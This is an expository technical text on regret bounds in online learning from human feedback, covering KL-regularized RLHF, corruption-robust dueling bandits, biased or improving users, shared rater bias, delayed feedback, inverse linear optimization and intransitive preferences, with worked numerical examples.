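### Language models and the pull of a reference model

In online reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model generates responses to each prompt, people compare them, and the model updates before the next batch. Recent regret bounds for this setting are logarithmic in T, but they use a different definition of regret from the √T bounds, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

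A policy here is a rule that gives every possible response a probability. Developers usually penalize a policy for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training, because training on preferences alone can damage abilities the model already has. The value of a policy π becomes

J(π) = average utility − (1/η) × KL(π, reference).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over responses produced by π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. A small η means a strong penalty. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(ηU). Regret is the sum over t of J(best policy) − J(πₜ).

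Suppose the reference policy for the news site picks each of the three articles a third of the time. With η = 1, the best policy shows A 26% of the time, B 31% and C 43%. Its average utility is 0.89, which is 0.23 less than always showing C, yet a site that follows this policy has no regret. With η = 10, the best policy shows C 96% of the time, and the difference shrinks to 0.015.

The penalty speeds up learning because J curves smoothly around its maximum. A small error in the estimated utilities shifts the policy slightly, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of the error. After t comparisons, the squared error is of order 1/t. Over a million rounds, the 1/t terms add up to about 14. Without the penalty, the terms are 1/√t and add up to about 2,000. Strongly convex losses sped up coactive learning for a similar reason.

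*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved a logarithmic regret bound for an optimistic algorithm that sees a numerical rating of each response, and remarked that the method should extend to comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved a logarithmic bound for comparisons with an algorithm that doesn't use optimism. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, September 2026) tightened that bound. In the table, N is the number of candidate utility functions and D is their eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a model that fits all the old data can still mispredict new data.

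| | Feedback | Exploration | Order of penalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Ratings | Optimism | ηD log(NT) |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | None added | ηe^(2η) D log(NT) |
| Wang and colleagues | Ratings or comparisons | None added | ηe^(2η) log(T) log(NT) |

(The second row uses the dependence on η that Wang and colleagues traced through the proof by Wu and colleagues.)

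A greedy learner, which acts on its current estimate as if it were correct, can get stuck in an ordinary bandit problem. The penalty prevents this. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response at least e^(−η) times its probability under the reference model. With η = 1 this minimum factor is 37%, so the learner keeps trying responses that it underrates. With η = 10 it is about 1 in 22,000, which is hardly any exploration, and the factor e^(2η) in the bounds reflects this.

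Wang and colleagues also proved an optimistic bound for comparisons, of order ηD or √(DT), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, their greedy bound is better if D is above about 100 at η = 1, but only if D is above about 5,600 at η = 3. As the penalty weakens, the √T rate returns. They simulated a small ratings problem with three contexts and three options and found the same pattern: the greedy learner had much lower regret than the optimistic one under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret under a very weak one. Wu and colleagues simulated comparisons with six options at η = 1 and found that the greedy learner's regret was slightly higher than that of the optimistic methods but grew at a similar rate.

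These theorems require more assumptions than the coactive ones. Coactive learning allows an adversary to choose the contexts, but here the prompts must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The true utility function must be among the candidates, though Wu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, also treat preferences that no single utility explains. The answers must follow the assumed model without bias. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 keeps the inverse slope of the logistic link at or below 5.1, so the problem of near-certain answers hardly arises.

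The bounds for greedy learning from comparisons also leave out half of the responses people see. The learner draws one response from its current policy and the other from the reference model, but only the first counts toward regret. In the news example, the reference article is worth 0.28 less than C on average, so the regret omits a loss of 280 over 1,000 rounds. This is reasonable if paid raters make the comparisons and the eventual users see only the trained model's responses. If readers compare the articles themselves, they bear an uncounted loss that grows in proportion to T.

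## Bias with a limited total

A constant 5-point bias against the better option can mislead a learner permanently, but many biases are temporary. For example, a competitor might pay for a few hundred fake clicks, a faulty page layout might stay up for a week, or a new user might need a month to find out what they like. Corruption budgets model such cases by capping the total bias over all rounds. In the usual model, an adversary can choose which answers to corrupt, within the cap, after seeing the options shown and the answer the user was about to give.

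Lykouris and colleagues studied ordinary bandits this way in 2018 and proved a bound in which the budget multiplies the regret. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved this to a bound in which the budget only adds to the regret. Motivated by click fraud and malicious users, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proved an additive bound for linear utilities in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, where the learner receives a rating of one option per round. Di and colleagues then adapted their method to comparisons.

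### Three ways to count bias

Di and colleagues let C be the number of flipped answers. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, add up shifts in utility, which make the user answer as if the difference between two options were larger or smaller than it is. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, add up shifts in the probability of preferring one option, and write ω for the cap on the total. Random errors that the link function already predicts don't count toward any of these three totals, so the reader of the three articles, who prefers article B to the better article C 42% of the time, still has a budget of zero.

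The table shows a bias that takes 5 points off an option's win rate in each of 10,000 comparisons, under the logistic link.

| Win rate without and with the bias | Flipped answers C | Total utility shift | Total probability shift ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | about 500 | about 2,000 | 500 |
| 99.3% and 94.3% | about 500 | about 21,900 | 500 |

To lower a win rate from 50% to 45%, an adversary has to turn 5 of every 100 answers from wins into losses, so a total probability shift of ω amounts to ω flips on average. C can be larger than ω if some flips favor one option and some the other. The same 5-point shift in win rate corresponds to a utility shift of 0.2 near a tie, but 2.2 when one option is far better.

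Slack, the shortfall in a user's correction, is also an amount of utility, but it measures what the user lost by making that correction. If article A's headline adds 0.3 to its apparent utility, a reader who sees B still returns C, so the slack at α = 1 is zero, although the round uses up 0.3 of a utility budget. If the headline adds 0.6, the reader returns A and the slack is 0.52. Slack therefore excludes biases that don't change the user's correction. Unlike the budgets, it includes random slips, at least until the analysis averages over them. Slacks can also be negative and offset each other, while budgets add up absolute values.

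Both kinds of error can add to regret without multiplying it. Each unit of slack adds 1/α to the preference perceptron's bound on total regret, and each flipped answer adds on the order of d/κ to the bound of Di and colleagues, where κ is the smallest slope of the link function. The perceptron's bound holds without safeguards or knowledge of the slack, but a learner that relies on comparisons needs safeguards, which require some idea of C.

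### How one lie can spoil many rounds

An answer about an unfamiliar pair moves the learner's estimate much more than an answer about a familiar one. After 1,000 comparisons of A with B, another one hardly changes the estimate, but the first comparison of B with C changes it a lot. The width of a pair, which the optimistic algorithm uses to measure its uncertainty, also measures how far one answer about that pair can move the estimate.

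He and colleagues explain why the number of corrupted answers, C, multiplies √T in the regret bound if the learner treats all answers equally. Measured in the same units as the confidence set, random noise moves the estimate by about √d, ignoring logarithms, however many answers there are. Each corrupted answer can move it by up to the width of its pair. Early widths can be close to 1, so C corrupted answers can move it by about C. To keep the true weights inside its confidence set, the learner has to raise the set's radius β from about √d to about √d + C. The widths sum to about √(dT), and regret is at most of order β times that sum, so the bound includes a term of about C√(dT).

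The remedy is to give an answer less weight when the pair's width exceeds some cap:

weight = min(1, cap / width).

With a cap of 0.1, a comparison of A and B, which has a width of 0.10, gets full weight, and a comparison of B and C, which has a width of 0.43, gets a weight of 0.23. One flipped answer in either comparison can't move the estimate by more than 0.1. All the flipped answers together can't move it by more than the total number of flips, C, times the cap. Di and colleagues set the cap to √d/(C√κ), which makes this limit √(d/κ), the same order as the noise. The radius can then stay at about √(d/κ) despite the flips.

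The learner pays for this protection by learning more slowly about unfamiliar pairs. In a round where the width exceeds the cap, the width equals weight × width²/cap. Every comparison shrinks the widths of similar pairs, and as a result the sum of weight × width² over all rounds is at most of order d/κ, up to logarithms. The widths in the rounds with reduced weight therefore add up to at most about d/(κ × cap) = C√(d/κ). Multiplying by the radius √(d/κ) gives dC/κ. The other rounds contribute the usual d√T/κ, so total regret is of order

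(d√T + dC)/κ.

Ignoring constants, logarithms and κ, the regret bound for ten features, 10,000 rounds and 50 flipped answers is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 with weights and about 16,800 without them.

The learner cannot tell which answers are false. It sets the weight from the pair alone, before any answer arrives, so an honest answer about B and C gets the same 0.23 as a false one. Di and colleagues nevertheless describe the weights as skepticism toward untrustworthy feedback. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, warns that such methods could filter out legitimate feedback from minorities as if it were an attack. People with unusual requests are likely to be the ones comparing unfamiliar pairs, and their answers gain weight only as similar ones accumulate.

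### Why some damage is unavoidable

Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, (d√T + dC)/κ, for general link functions. A small example shows why the bound includes C. Suppose the site has only articles A and B, one is better by 0.2, and the site doesn't know which. The better article should win 55% of the time. An adversary can lower this to 50% by flipping 5 of every 100 answers, so 50 flips are enough for about 1,000 rounds.

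During those rounds the answers are random and carry no information. The site loses 0.2 per round if it shows both articles. If it shows one article twice, it loses either nothing or 0.4, which also averages 0.2 over the two possibilities. The site therefore loses about 200 in total, or 4 per flip, which is the inverse of the logistic curve's slope at a tie. The factor d arises when there are many candidates and only one is better. The adversary then needs to flip answers only when the learner tries that candidate, so the budget lasts for more rounds.

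For the logistic link, the refined algorithm removes κ from the √T term but not from the corruption term. An adversary can reserve its flips for comparisons on the flat part of the logistic curve, where each flip distorts the estimated utility most.

Corruption costs even more if the service is judged by its worst results. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, define regret by the average outcome among the worst fraction p of cases. Their learner compares one result per episode with a fixed reference and uses the same kind of weights. With K episodes, its regret is of order

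(d/κ)√(K/p) + dC/(κp).

If p is 5%, the learning term is about 4.5 times as large as for ordinary averages, and the corruption term is 20 times as large. A case among the worst 5% counts up to 20 times as much as in an ordinary average, so an error about that case does too.

### When nobody knows C

The cap on the weights depends on C, which a service usually doesn't know, so Di and colleagues have the learner use a guess. If the true number of flips is no more than the guess, the bound holds with the guess in place of C. If the true number is higher, regret is only guaranteed to be at most of order T.

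A guess of √T leaves the order of the bound at d√T/κ. It protects against 100 flips in 10,000 rounds, which is 1% of answers, but only 1,000 in a million rounds, or 0.1%. Protecting against flips in about 3% of answers over a million rounds requires a guess of roughly T^0.75 = 31,623. The bound is then about 30 times larger, even if every user is honest.

He and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for linear utilities. Any learner with near-optimal regret on uncorrupted feedback has regret of order T in some problem where the corruption totals about √T. A learner with somewhat higher regret on uncorrupted feedback, such as T^0.75, may still have sublinear regret in those problems.

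The result concerns adversaries that act after seeing the learner's choice. In the earlier work on unrelated options, the adversary acts before seeing that choice, and each round uses up budget equal to the largest corruption of any option, whether or not the learner picks it. The learner in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* needs no advance knowledge of the budget. For comparisons of unrelated options, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* proves that regret is sublinear whenever total corruption grows more slowly than T.

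### A user who keeps improving

Cheng and colleagues assume that people get better at judging options as they gain experience. This is a less harsh model of an ordinary person than an adversary that flips answers at the worst possible moments. In round t, the bias can shift the utility difference by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1, so the total shift over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ. In the table, the constant is 1.

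| ρ | T^ρ for T = 1,000,000 | Largest bias allowed in the last round | Rounds needed to halve the allowed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 times as many |
| 0.75 | 31,623 | 0.032 | 16 times as many |
| 0.9 | 251,189 | 0.25 | 1,024 times as many |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | never halves |

Cheng and colleagues prove that regret with such a user is of order d × max(√T, T^ρ) in the worst case, even if the learner knows ρ. This matches the order of the lower bounds for arbitrary corruption with the same total, T^ρ, but no schedule. Their main theorem concerns options that vary continuously, with a utility that curves down from a single best point, but they prove the same lower bound for linear utilities.

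The proof starts with an easier problem, in which the learner sees noisy utilities directly. In a rough one-dimensional version, the option is a setting a, such as how much longer than usual a draft should be, with utility θa − a²/2. The best setting is θ, which is either β or −β for some small β, and a can be either of these or anything between them. The user's bias cancels the term θa, so the learner sees only −a²/2 plus noise and cannot tell whether θ is β or −β. Whatever setting it picks, its loss averaged over the two cases is at least β²/2 per round.

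A bias of at most β² is enough to cancel the term. If β² = T^(ρ−1), the bias stays within the limit in every round up to T, and total regret is at least T^ρ/2. With ρ = 0.75 and a million rounds, a bias of at most 0.032 hides a preference worth about 0.016 per round, which adds up to a regret of roughly 15,800.

The user in this proof doesn't improve. The limit on the bias shrinks over time, but the bias is never larger than the final limit, and all the regret comes from this small bias lasting the whole run. The assumption that the user's errors must shrink rules out large biases late in the run, but the adversary doesn't need those.

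The hard case is a different user for every T, as with the √T lower bound for comparisons. When the gaps between options are fixed, feedback that becomes less biased over time can help a great deal. A bias of t^(ρ−1) falls below the gap of 0.32 between articles C and B after about 95 rounds for ρ = 0.75, and after about 89,000 for ρ = 0.9. From then on, new comparisons of the two favor C, although a learner that gives old answers equal weight will need longer to recover.

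For continuous options, Cheng and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It compares the current option with a random variation and moves toward the winner, taking smaller steps when ρ is larger. In their five-dimensional simulations of 100,000 rounds, regret grew no faster than their theorem guarantees.

If ρ is unknown, the algorithm can use the step size suited to an unbiased user. For larger values of ρ, the bound then becomes roughly T^(ρ + 0.25), which is sublinear only for ρ below 0.75. With ρ = 0.6 and a million rounds, that is about 126,000, compared with 4,000 for a learner that knows ρ. Smaller steps tolerate more bias but slow down learning from unbiased users. (He and colleagues' impossibility result covers linear utilities, so it doesn't conflict with sublinear regret here at totals above √T.)

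### Several raters, one shared bias

Companies that train language models often collect several judgments of the same output. Shi and colleagues study a learner that works in K episodes, each a sequence of steps such as the turns of a conversation. After each episode, M sources, which may be people or automated judges, compare the result with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's result may differ from the ideal probability by a total of at most ω over all episodes. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference, so it can't exceed 1 per episode.

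If the learner knows how its actions change the situation from one step to the next, regret is of order

d√(K/M) + dω,

and no learner can guarantee better than the larger of √(K/M) and ω, up to logarithms and the factor d. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 10, leaving out constants, √(K/M) + ω is 50 + 10 = 60.

The paper's abstract gives the bound for its general algorithm as √(K/M) + ω, but learning the step-to-step transitions increases it. For episodes of H steps and transitions with d′ features, the corruption term becomes ω(d + Hd′), and there is another term of order √(H²d′³K). With K = 10,000, five steps and four features, that term alone is 4,000. Going from 4 raters to 16 lowers the √(K/M) term from 50 to 25 but leaves the 4,000 unchanged, because extra raters judge the same episodes and provide no more information about the transitions. The abstract's bound therefore describes one-step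 problems, such as choosing an article, much better than long interactions.

Averaging over raters reduces noise but not a bias that they share. Near a tie, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single answer, 0.25 for the average of four independent answers, and 0.05 for the average of 100. If every rater is 5 percentage points too likely to prefer the longer text, the average is 5 points too high whether there are four raters or 100. Biases in opposite directions would cancel, but the guarantee must also cover sources that share one bias, because the budget allows it. With K = 10,000 and ω = 10, the two terms are equal at 100 raters. Increasing the number of raters from 4 to 100 lowers the sum of the two terms from 60 to 20, but 10,000 raters would lower it only to 11.

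### What it costs to ignore the bias

Shi and colleagues also show that regret can be at least of order ω√K, or K if that is smaller, for a learner that averages all the answers, weights every episode equally, and allows only for random noise in its confidence set. In the example with ω = 10, this is 1,000 instead of 60. In the proof, all the raters have the same bias, and the ω√K rate comes from earlier work on corrupted bandits.

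A simpler case shows how a short-lived bias can do lasting harm. Suppose a system can use an old plan that beats the reference half the time or a new one that beats it 60% of the time. It stops trying the new plan once it is 99% sure that the plan wins less than half the time. With one rater, ten losses in a row are enough, because Hoeffding's inequality then puts the win rate below 48%. A bias that forces those ten losses shifts the win probability by 0.6 each time, for a total of only 6. The system loses 0.1 in each of the remaining 9,990 episodes, or 999 in total. Over a million episodes, the loss would be about 100,000, far more than ω√K, which would be 6,000.

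When more raters share a bias, a smaller shift per rater can cause this mistake. Four such raters produce 12 losses in three episodes, so a total shift of 1.8 per rater is enough to make the system abandon the new plan. The system treats their answers as independent evidence, so it reaches high confidence in fewer episodes. A system that allowed for a budget of 10 would keep trying the new plan, because the average of n answers from one rater could be off by up to 10/n.

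As before, allowing for the bias requires guessing its size. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M), the largest value that doesn't change the order of the learning term. This value is 50 with 4 raters and 10 with 100, so under this rule a larger panel has less protection against a shared bias.

### Late answers

Feedback can also arrive late. A client may comment on a draft a week after receiving it, when the system has already written 50 more. Oh studies comparisons that may be both late and corrupted, and explains why the two problems could make each other worse. While many answers are outstanding, the learner has less data, so each answer that arrives, true or false, moves the estimate further. A standard analysis then gives a regret term of order C × D, where D measures the delay.

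Oh avoids the product by changing how the learner computes the weights. The answers are late, but the learner knows which pairs it has shown as soon as it shows them. Its widths can therefore take every past pair into account, including those still waiting for an answer. This fixes the weight of each comparison at the moment of choice, and an adversary can't change the weight by delaying answers. Only answers that have arrived enter the estimate itself. Missing answers and false answers then cause separate errors, and regret is of order

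d(√T + C + D).

D is the average delay in rounds if delays are random, and the square root of the total delay if an adversary sets them. With 10,000 rounds, 25 flipped answers and random delays averaging 100 rounds, √T + C + D is 225, while √T + C × D would be 2,600. Oh proves a lower bound that matches up to a factor of √d when an adversary sets the delays. Running the algorithm doesn't require knowing which kind of delay occurs, but the theorem's cap on the weights is computed from C + D, so the learner needs estimates of both C and D.

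Oh's model also covers facts that emerge only after the choice, such as whether a delivered meal arrived hot. The learner must predict them from what it knows beforehand, and the upper bound has an extra term if these predictions improve slowly. The lower bound does not account for such facts.

### Does people's bias run out?

Under all of these guarantees, average regret goes to zero only if the budget C grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Click fraud may meet this condition if the attacker pays for each false click and has limited money. It doesn't if fraudsters account for a steady 1% of traffic. C is then 100 after 10,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, when a learner that guessed √T can withstand only 1,000. He et al. point out that their bound also applies when a model is off by up to a fixed amount ε in every round. The budget is then εT, and the bound includes a term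 dεT, which grows in proportion to T.

The main argument for applying this assumption to ordinary users is that they learn. Cheng and colleagues cite behavioral studies of how people balance trying new things with sticking to what they know, and conclude that errors tend to shrink as people use a system. They don't estimate ρ from anyone's behavior, and their experiments use simulated users. The studies make improvement plausible, but a theorem also requires a rate of improvement. At ρ = 0.9, a user who improves steadily still has an allowed bias of 0.25 after a million rounds.

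*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason why errors might shrink at a particular rate. Like the system, the user doesn't know the true weights w⋆, and estimates them from items already tried. If the user learned as well as a good statistical method, the error for familiar kinds of items would fall roughly as 1/√t. For less capable users, it falls as t^(γ−1/2), for some γ between 0 and 1/2. The system's regret is then of order d²T^(1/2+γ), up to logarithms, which corresponds to ρ = 1/2 + γ. As γ approaches 1/2, the user stops converging on the true weights and regret becomes linear. Cheng and colleagues' lower bound for linear utilities shows that this dependence on T can't be improved.

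In this model, experience matters more than time. A reader who has never tried a thorough article may misjudge it, turn it down, and never find out that it was the best choice. Yao and colleagues describe a loop in which biased recommendations bias what the user learns, which biases the user's answers and then the next recommendations. The user's errors therefore shrink only for the kinds of items that the system gets the user to try. Yao and colleagues test their algorithm on synthetic data, so the user's improvement is an assumption in the tests as well.

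Shi and colleagues cite studies that found substantial disagreement and bias among the people and models that supply feedback, and they describe these mismatches as systematic and persistent. This suggests that bias is common, but also that its total is not small. If a rater favors long answers by 5 percentage points in every episode, the total bias ω is 500 after 10,000 episodes and 50,000 after a million.

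When a system learns from many users together, the total bias may not level off even if every user improves. Suppose each user's bias is 1/√t in their t-th round. One user who stays for a million rounds contributes a total bias of about 2,000. A thousand users who stay for 1,000 rounds each contribute about 62 apiece, or 62,000 altogether, because each starts as a beginner. If new users keep replacing old ones at that pace, the average bias remains about 0.06 per round.

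## What regret is measured against

A learner's average regret can be guaranteed to go to zero even if the user's bias never fades, provided that regret compares the learner's options with what the user chose instead of with what was best for the user. The learner then only has to do about as well as the user does. Several published bounds use this benchmark and look stronger than bounds against the best option, partly because the benchmark is easier to meet.

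### Learning by watching someone choose

The change of benchmark is easiest to see in online inverse linear optimization. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical resident who learns from an attending physician. For each patient, the resident recommends one of the available treatments, then sees which one the attending picks. The attending never explains the choice or says how much worse the resident's recommendation was. In the standard model, the attending always picks the best treatment under fixed weights on features such as effectiveness and side effects.

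Bärmann and colleagues started this line of work with an algorithm based on gradient descent. The learner begins with any weights in a bounded convex set that contains the true weights w⋆. In each round it presents the option yₜ that scores highest under its current weights wₜ, sees the user's choice ȳₜ, and adds ηΔₜ to its weights. Here η is a step size and Δₜ = φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ). If the new weights fall outside the set, the learner moves them to the nearest point inside. Apart from the step size and this last move, the update is the same as the preference perceptron's.

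The proof follows the distance between the learner's weights and the true ones. Multiplying out the update gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w⋆‖² − 2η(w⋆ − wₜ) · Δₜ + η²‖Δₜ‖².

Write eₜ for (w⋆ − wₜ) · Δₜ. This is the true utility of the user's choice minus that of the learner's option, plus the margin by which the learner's weights score its own option higher. That margin is never negative, so eₜ is at least as large as the round's regret against the user's choice. Adding up the inequality over T rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

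e₁ + … + e_T ≤ L²/(2η) + 2ηR²T,

where L is the largest distance between two points in the set of weights and R caps the length of the feature vectors. With η = L/(2R√T), the right side is 2LR√T. A step size that shrinks from round to round gives 3LR√T without requiring T in advance.

This argument doesn't require the user to choose well. It limits how far the learner can fall behind the user's actual choices, and assuming a perfect user just means that those choices are the best available. Bärmann and colleagues point out that without this assumption, if utilities are positive and each choice has at least 95% of the best available utility, the learner's options are also guaranteed to reach 95% of the best in the long run, but no more.

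### From √T to ln T

*Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, by Sakaue, Tsuchiya, Bao and Oki, replaces gradient descent with the online Newton step, which keeps a matrix of past updates, as the second-order perceptron does. With d features, and ignoring constants, the method guarantees that

e₁ + … + e_T ≤ (d ln T)/η + η(e₁² + … + e_T²).

For a perfect user, eₜ is never negative. If it also never exceeds B, then eₜ² ≤ Beₜ. Setting η = 1/(5B) makes the last term at most a fifth of the left side, and subtracting it from both sides leaves a bound of order Bd ln T.

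Other researchers had already reached d ln T, but their methods kept track of every weight vector that was still possible, in a region that gained boundaries with each round. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the cheapest of these methods needs at least d⁵T³ operations per round. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, that is 10¹⁷, compared with about a thousand for the online Newton step when the weights lie in a ball. (Both figures leave out the work of finding the top-scoring option.)

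When the user's choices are imperfect, eₜ can be negative. In such a round the learner's option is better than the user's choice by at least the size of eₜ, so the user must have fallen short of the best option by at least that much. If sₜ is the user's shortfall, it follows that eₜ² ≤ Beₜ + 2Bsₜ in every round. The total shortfall D_T = s₁ + … + s_T therefore enters the bound with η in front of it, and the best step size depends on D_T, which the learner doesn't know. Sakaue and colleagues use MetaGrad, a method that runs on the order of ln T copies of the online Newton step with different step sizes and combines their answers. Treating B as a constant, regret against the user's choices is then at most of order

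d ln T + √(D_T d ln T).

### What the easier benchmark leaves out

Regret against the best options equals regret against the user's choices plus the user's total shortfall D_T, as with slack at α = 1. Adding D_T to a bound on regret against the user's choices therefore gives a bound on regret against the best options.

Suppose there are ten features and the user loses 0.05 per round. The table leaves out constants.

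| Rounds | D_T | Bound against the user's choices | Per round | Bound against the best options | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 307 | 0.031 | 807 | 0.081 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,766 | 0.003 | 52,766 | 0.053 |

Average regret goes to zero when measured against the user's choices, but to 0.05 when measured against the best options, because the user's own choices already fall short of them by 0.05 on average.

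Sakaue and colleagues defend the easier benchmark by correctly pointing out that nothing better is possible in general. If the user's choices are unrelated to the true weights, a learner can't infer anything about those weights, and its regret against the best options grows in proportion to T. The two benchmarks hardly differ for a user who chooses nearly perfectly. But for a user with a persistent bias, the guarantee only means that the learner imitates the user's choices well.

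Adding D_T can also be too pessimistic, because a learner may do better than the user it watches. Suppose the reader of the three articles, with true weights (0.6, 0.8), picks article C but slips to A once in ten rounds. The reader loses an average of 0.052 per round to these slips. Over 10,000 rounds, a site that always presents C has a regret of −520 against the reader's choices and zero against the best options. If the reader instead always picks B, a site that copies this has zero regret against the reader's choices and 3,200 against the best options. The size of D_T alone does not show whether a learner can correct the user's errors.

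Cai and colleagues prove a bound on regret measured against the user's choices under an even weaker assumption, that each choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation. An attending who approves whatever the resident suggests meets this condition, and the resident then has zero regret no matter how poor the treatments are.

### Bounds that stop growing

In 2026, the regret bounds for perfect users became independent of T. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) proved the first bound of order d for arbitrary option sets, using an algorithm whose computation per round grows roughly as T^d. Cai and colleagues achieved the same order with about d² operations per round, not counting those needed to find the top-scoring option.

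Cai and colleagues removed the logarithm by changing how the proof tracks what the learner has found out. Earlier proofs used the logarithm of the determinant of the learner's matrix, which can keep growing for as long as the learner runs. The new proof uses the trace of the matrix's inverse square root, which starts at d and can only shrink toward zero. Each update reduces the trace in proportion to the squared length of the step, as measured through the matrix. The sum of the squared lengths therefore has a fixed bound, and so does the regret.

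*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper bound to 13√d, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Sakaue had proved an upper bound of the same order a few weeks earlier, but with a much larger constant and no guarantee of polynomial running time. For ten features, with weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, the proven upper bounds on total regret compare as follows.

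| Method | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, Bärmann and colleagues | 600 | 6,000 |
| Cai and colleagues | 208 | 208 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 | 40 |

For imperfect users, the gains are smaller than they look. For the user who loses 0.05 per round, Sakaue's bound of order √d + d^(1/4)√D_T comes to about 401 after a million rounds, 85% below the previous 2,766. Measured against the best options, however, the bound falls by less than 5%, from 52,766 to 50,401. Of that remaining total, 50,000 is the user's own shortfall, which a better bound of this kind cannot reduce.

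### Choices that reveal an order

Earlier in the year, *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) had given a bound independent of T for option sets that are M-convex. The options in such a set are lists of whole numbers with an exchange property. If option A has more of one feature than option B, there is always a second feature of which A has less than B, such that moving one unit from the first feature to the second in A, and from the second to the first in B, gives two lists that are also in the set.

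For example, suppose an editor picks three of ten articles for a newsletter. Each feature records whether one article is included, and each article has its own weight. If two selections differ, the editor can swap an article found only in one for an article found only in the other, and both selections will still have three articles.

On an M-convex set, an option is best exactly when no single exchange improves it. If the weights all differ, each choice shows that every chosen item has a higher weight than any item that could have replaced it. An editor who picks articles 1, 2 and 3 out of ten values each of them above each of the other seven, which gives 21 comparisons. The learner records these comparisons and always uses weights that agree with them. The learner can choose differently from the editor only when the editor's choice reveals a comparison that the learner hadn't recorded. There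 are 45 pairs of articles, so the learner makes at most 45 mistakes.

Oki and Sakaue reduce this number by having the learner use the center of gravity of the region of all weights between 0 and 1 that fit the recorded comparisons. A theorem of Grünbaum implies that each mistake removes at least 1/e, or 37%, of the region's volume. The region always contains the part in which the weights have the true order, which takes up 1/d! of the original volume. The learner can therefore make at most 32 mistakes with ten articles, and at most 793 with a hundred, which form 4,950 pairs. The bound on regret is of order d log d, assuming that each mistake adds at most a constant to the regret.

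Suppose the editor also makes mistakes, and C of the editor's choices are not the best ones. A false comparison does no harm until it contradicts a true one, for example when the records place article 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. The learner then deletes all its records and starts again. Each restart requires at least one wrong choice since the previous restart, so there are at most C restarts. Regret is therefore at most of order (C + 1)d log d, and the learner doesn't need C as an input.

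The benchmark makes little difference in this result. Each wrong choice by the editor falls short of the best selection by at most a constant, so measuring against the best selections adds at most a constant times C to the regret, and the bound is already larger than that. But C counts all wrong choices equally, however small the error. An editor who falls short by 0.05 in every round has C = T, which makes the bound worse than the trivial one. Like the corruption budgets for comparisons, this bound suits rare errors.

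Later results cover all option sets, but the M-convex bound still has one advantage for perfect users. It limits the number of rounds in which the learner loses anything, whereas a cap of 40 on total regret allows infinitely many small losses. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) also proves a limit on the number of mistakes, for options made of whole numbers and assuming a uniform margin between the best option and the others.

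### Preferences that go in a circle

Oki and Sakaue's learner treats a cycle as proof that at least one choice was wrong. This follows only if all the choices are based on one fixed utility, and people's comparisons aren't always. Suppose readers compare three versions of a newsletter, two at a time, with these results.

| | Against short | Against detailed | Against funny | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
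| Short wins | – | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Detailed wins | 20% | – | 60% | 40% |
| Funny wins | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

Suppose that in pairwise comparisons a short version beats a detailed one, the detailed one beats a funny one, and the funny one beats the short one. No utility function can represent this cycle, because each version would need a higher utility than the one it beats. The cycle can come from one reader who attends to something different in each pair, or from a population whose members each have a consistent ranking. In either case, no version has the highest utility, so regret must be measured against another benchmark.

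A **Condorcet winner** is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. If a single utility function and a link function explain the answers, the option with the highest utility is the Condorcet winner. The newsletter example has no Condorcet winner, so Condorcet regret is undefined there.

The **Borda winner** is the option with the highest average win rate against the others, so it always exists, although there may be ties. Here, the short version is the Borda winner, with an average win rate of 60%.

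A **von Neumann winner** is a lottery over the options that no single option beats more than half the time. The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that such a lottery exists. In this example, it picks the funny version 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Against the short version, it wins 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 50% of the time.

The best behavior depends on which benchmark is used. A site that always sends the short version has no Borda regret, but 60% of readers would have preferred the funny one. A site that follows the lottery can't lose to any single version, but its average Borda score is 50%, 10 points below the short version's. Each site has a regret of 0.1 per newsletter under the other's benchmark, so its total regret there grows in proportion to T.

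The Condorcet and Borda benchmarks can differ even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose option A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is 51%, while B's is 69.5%.

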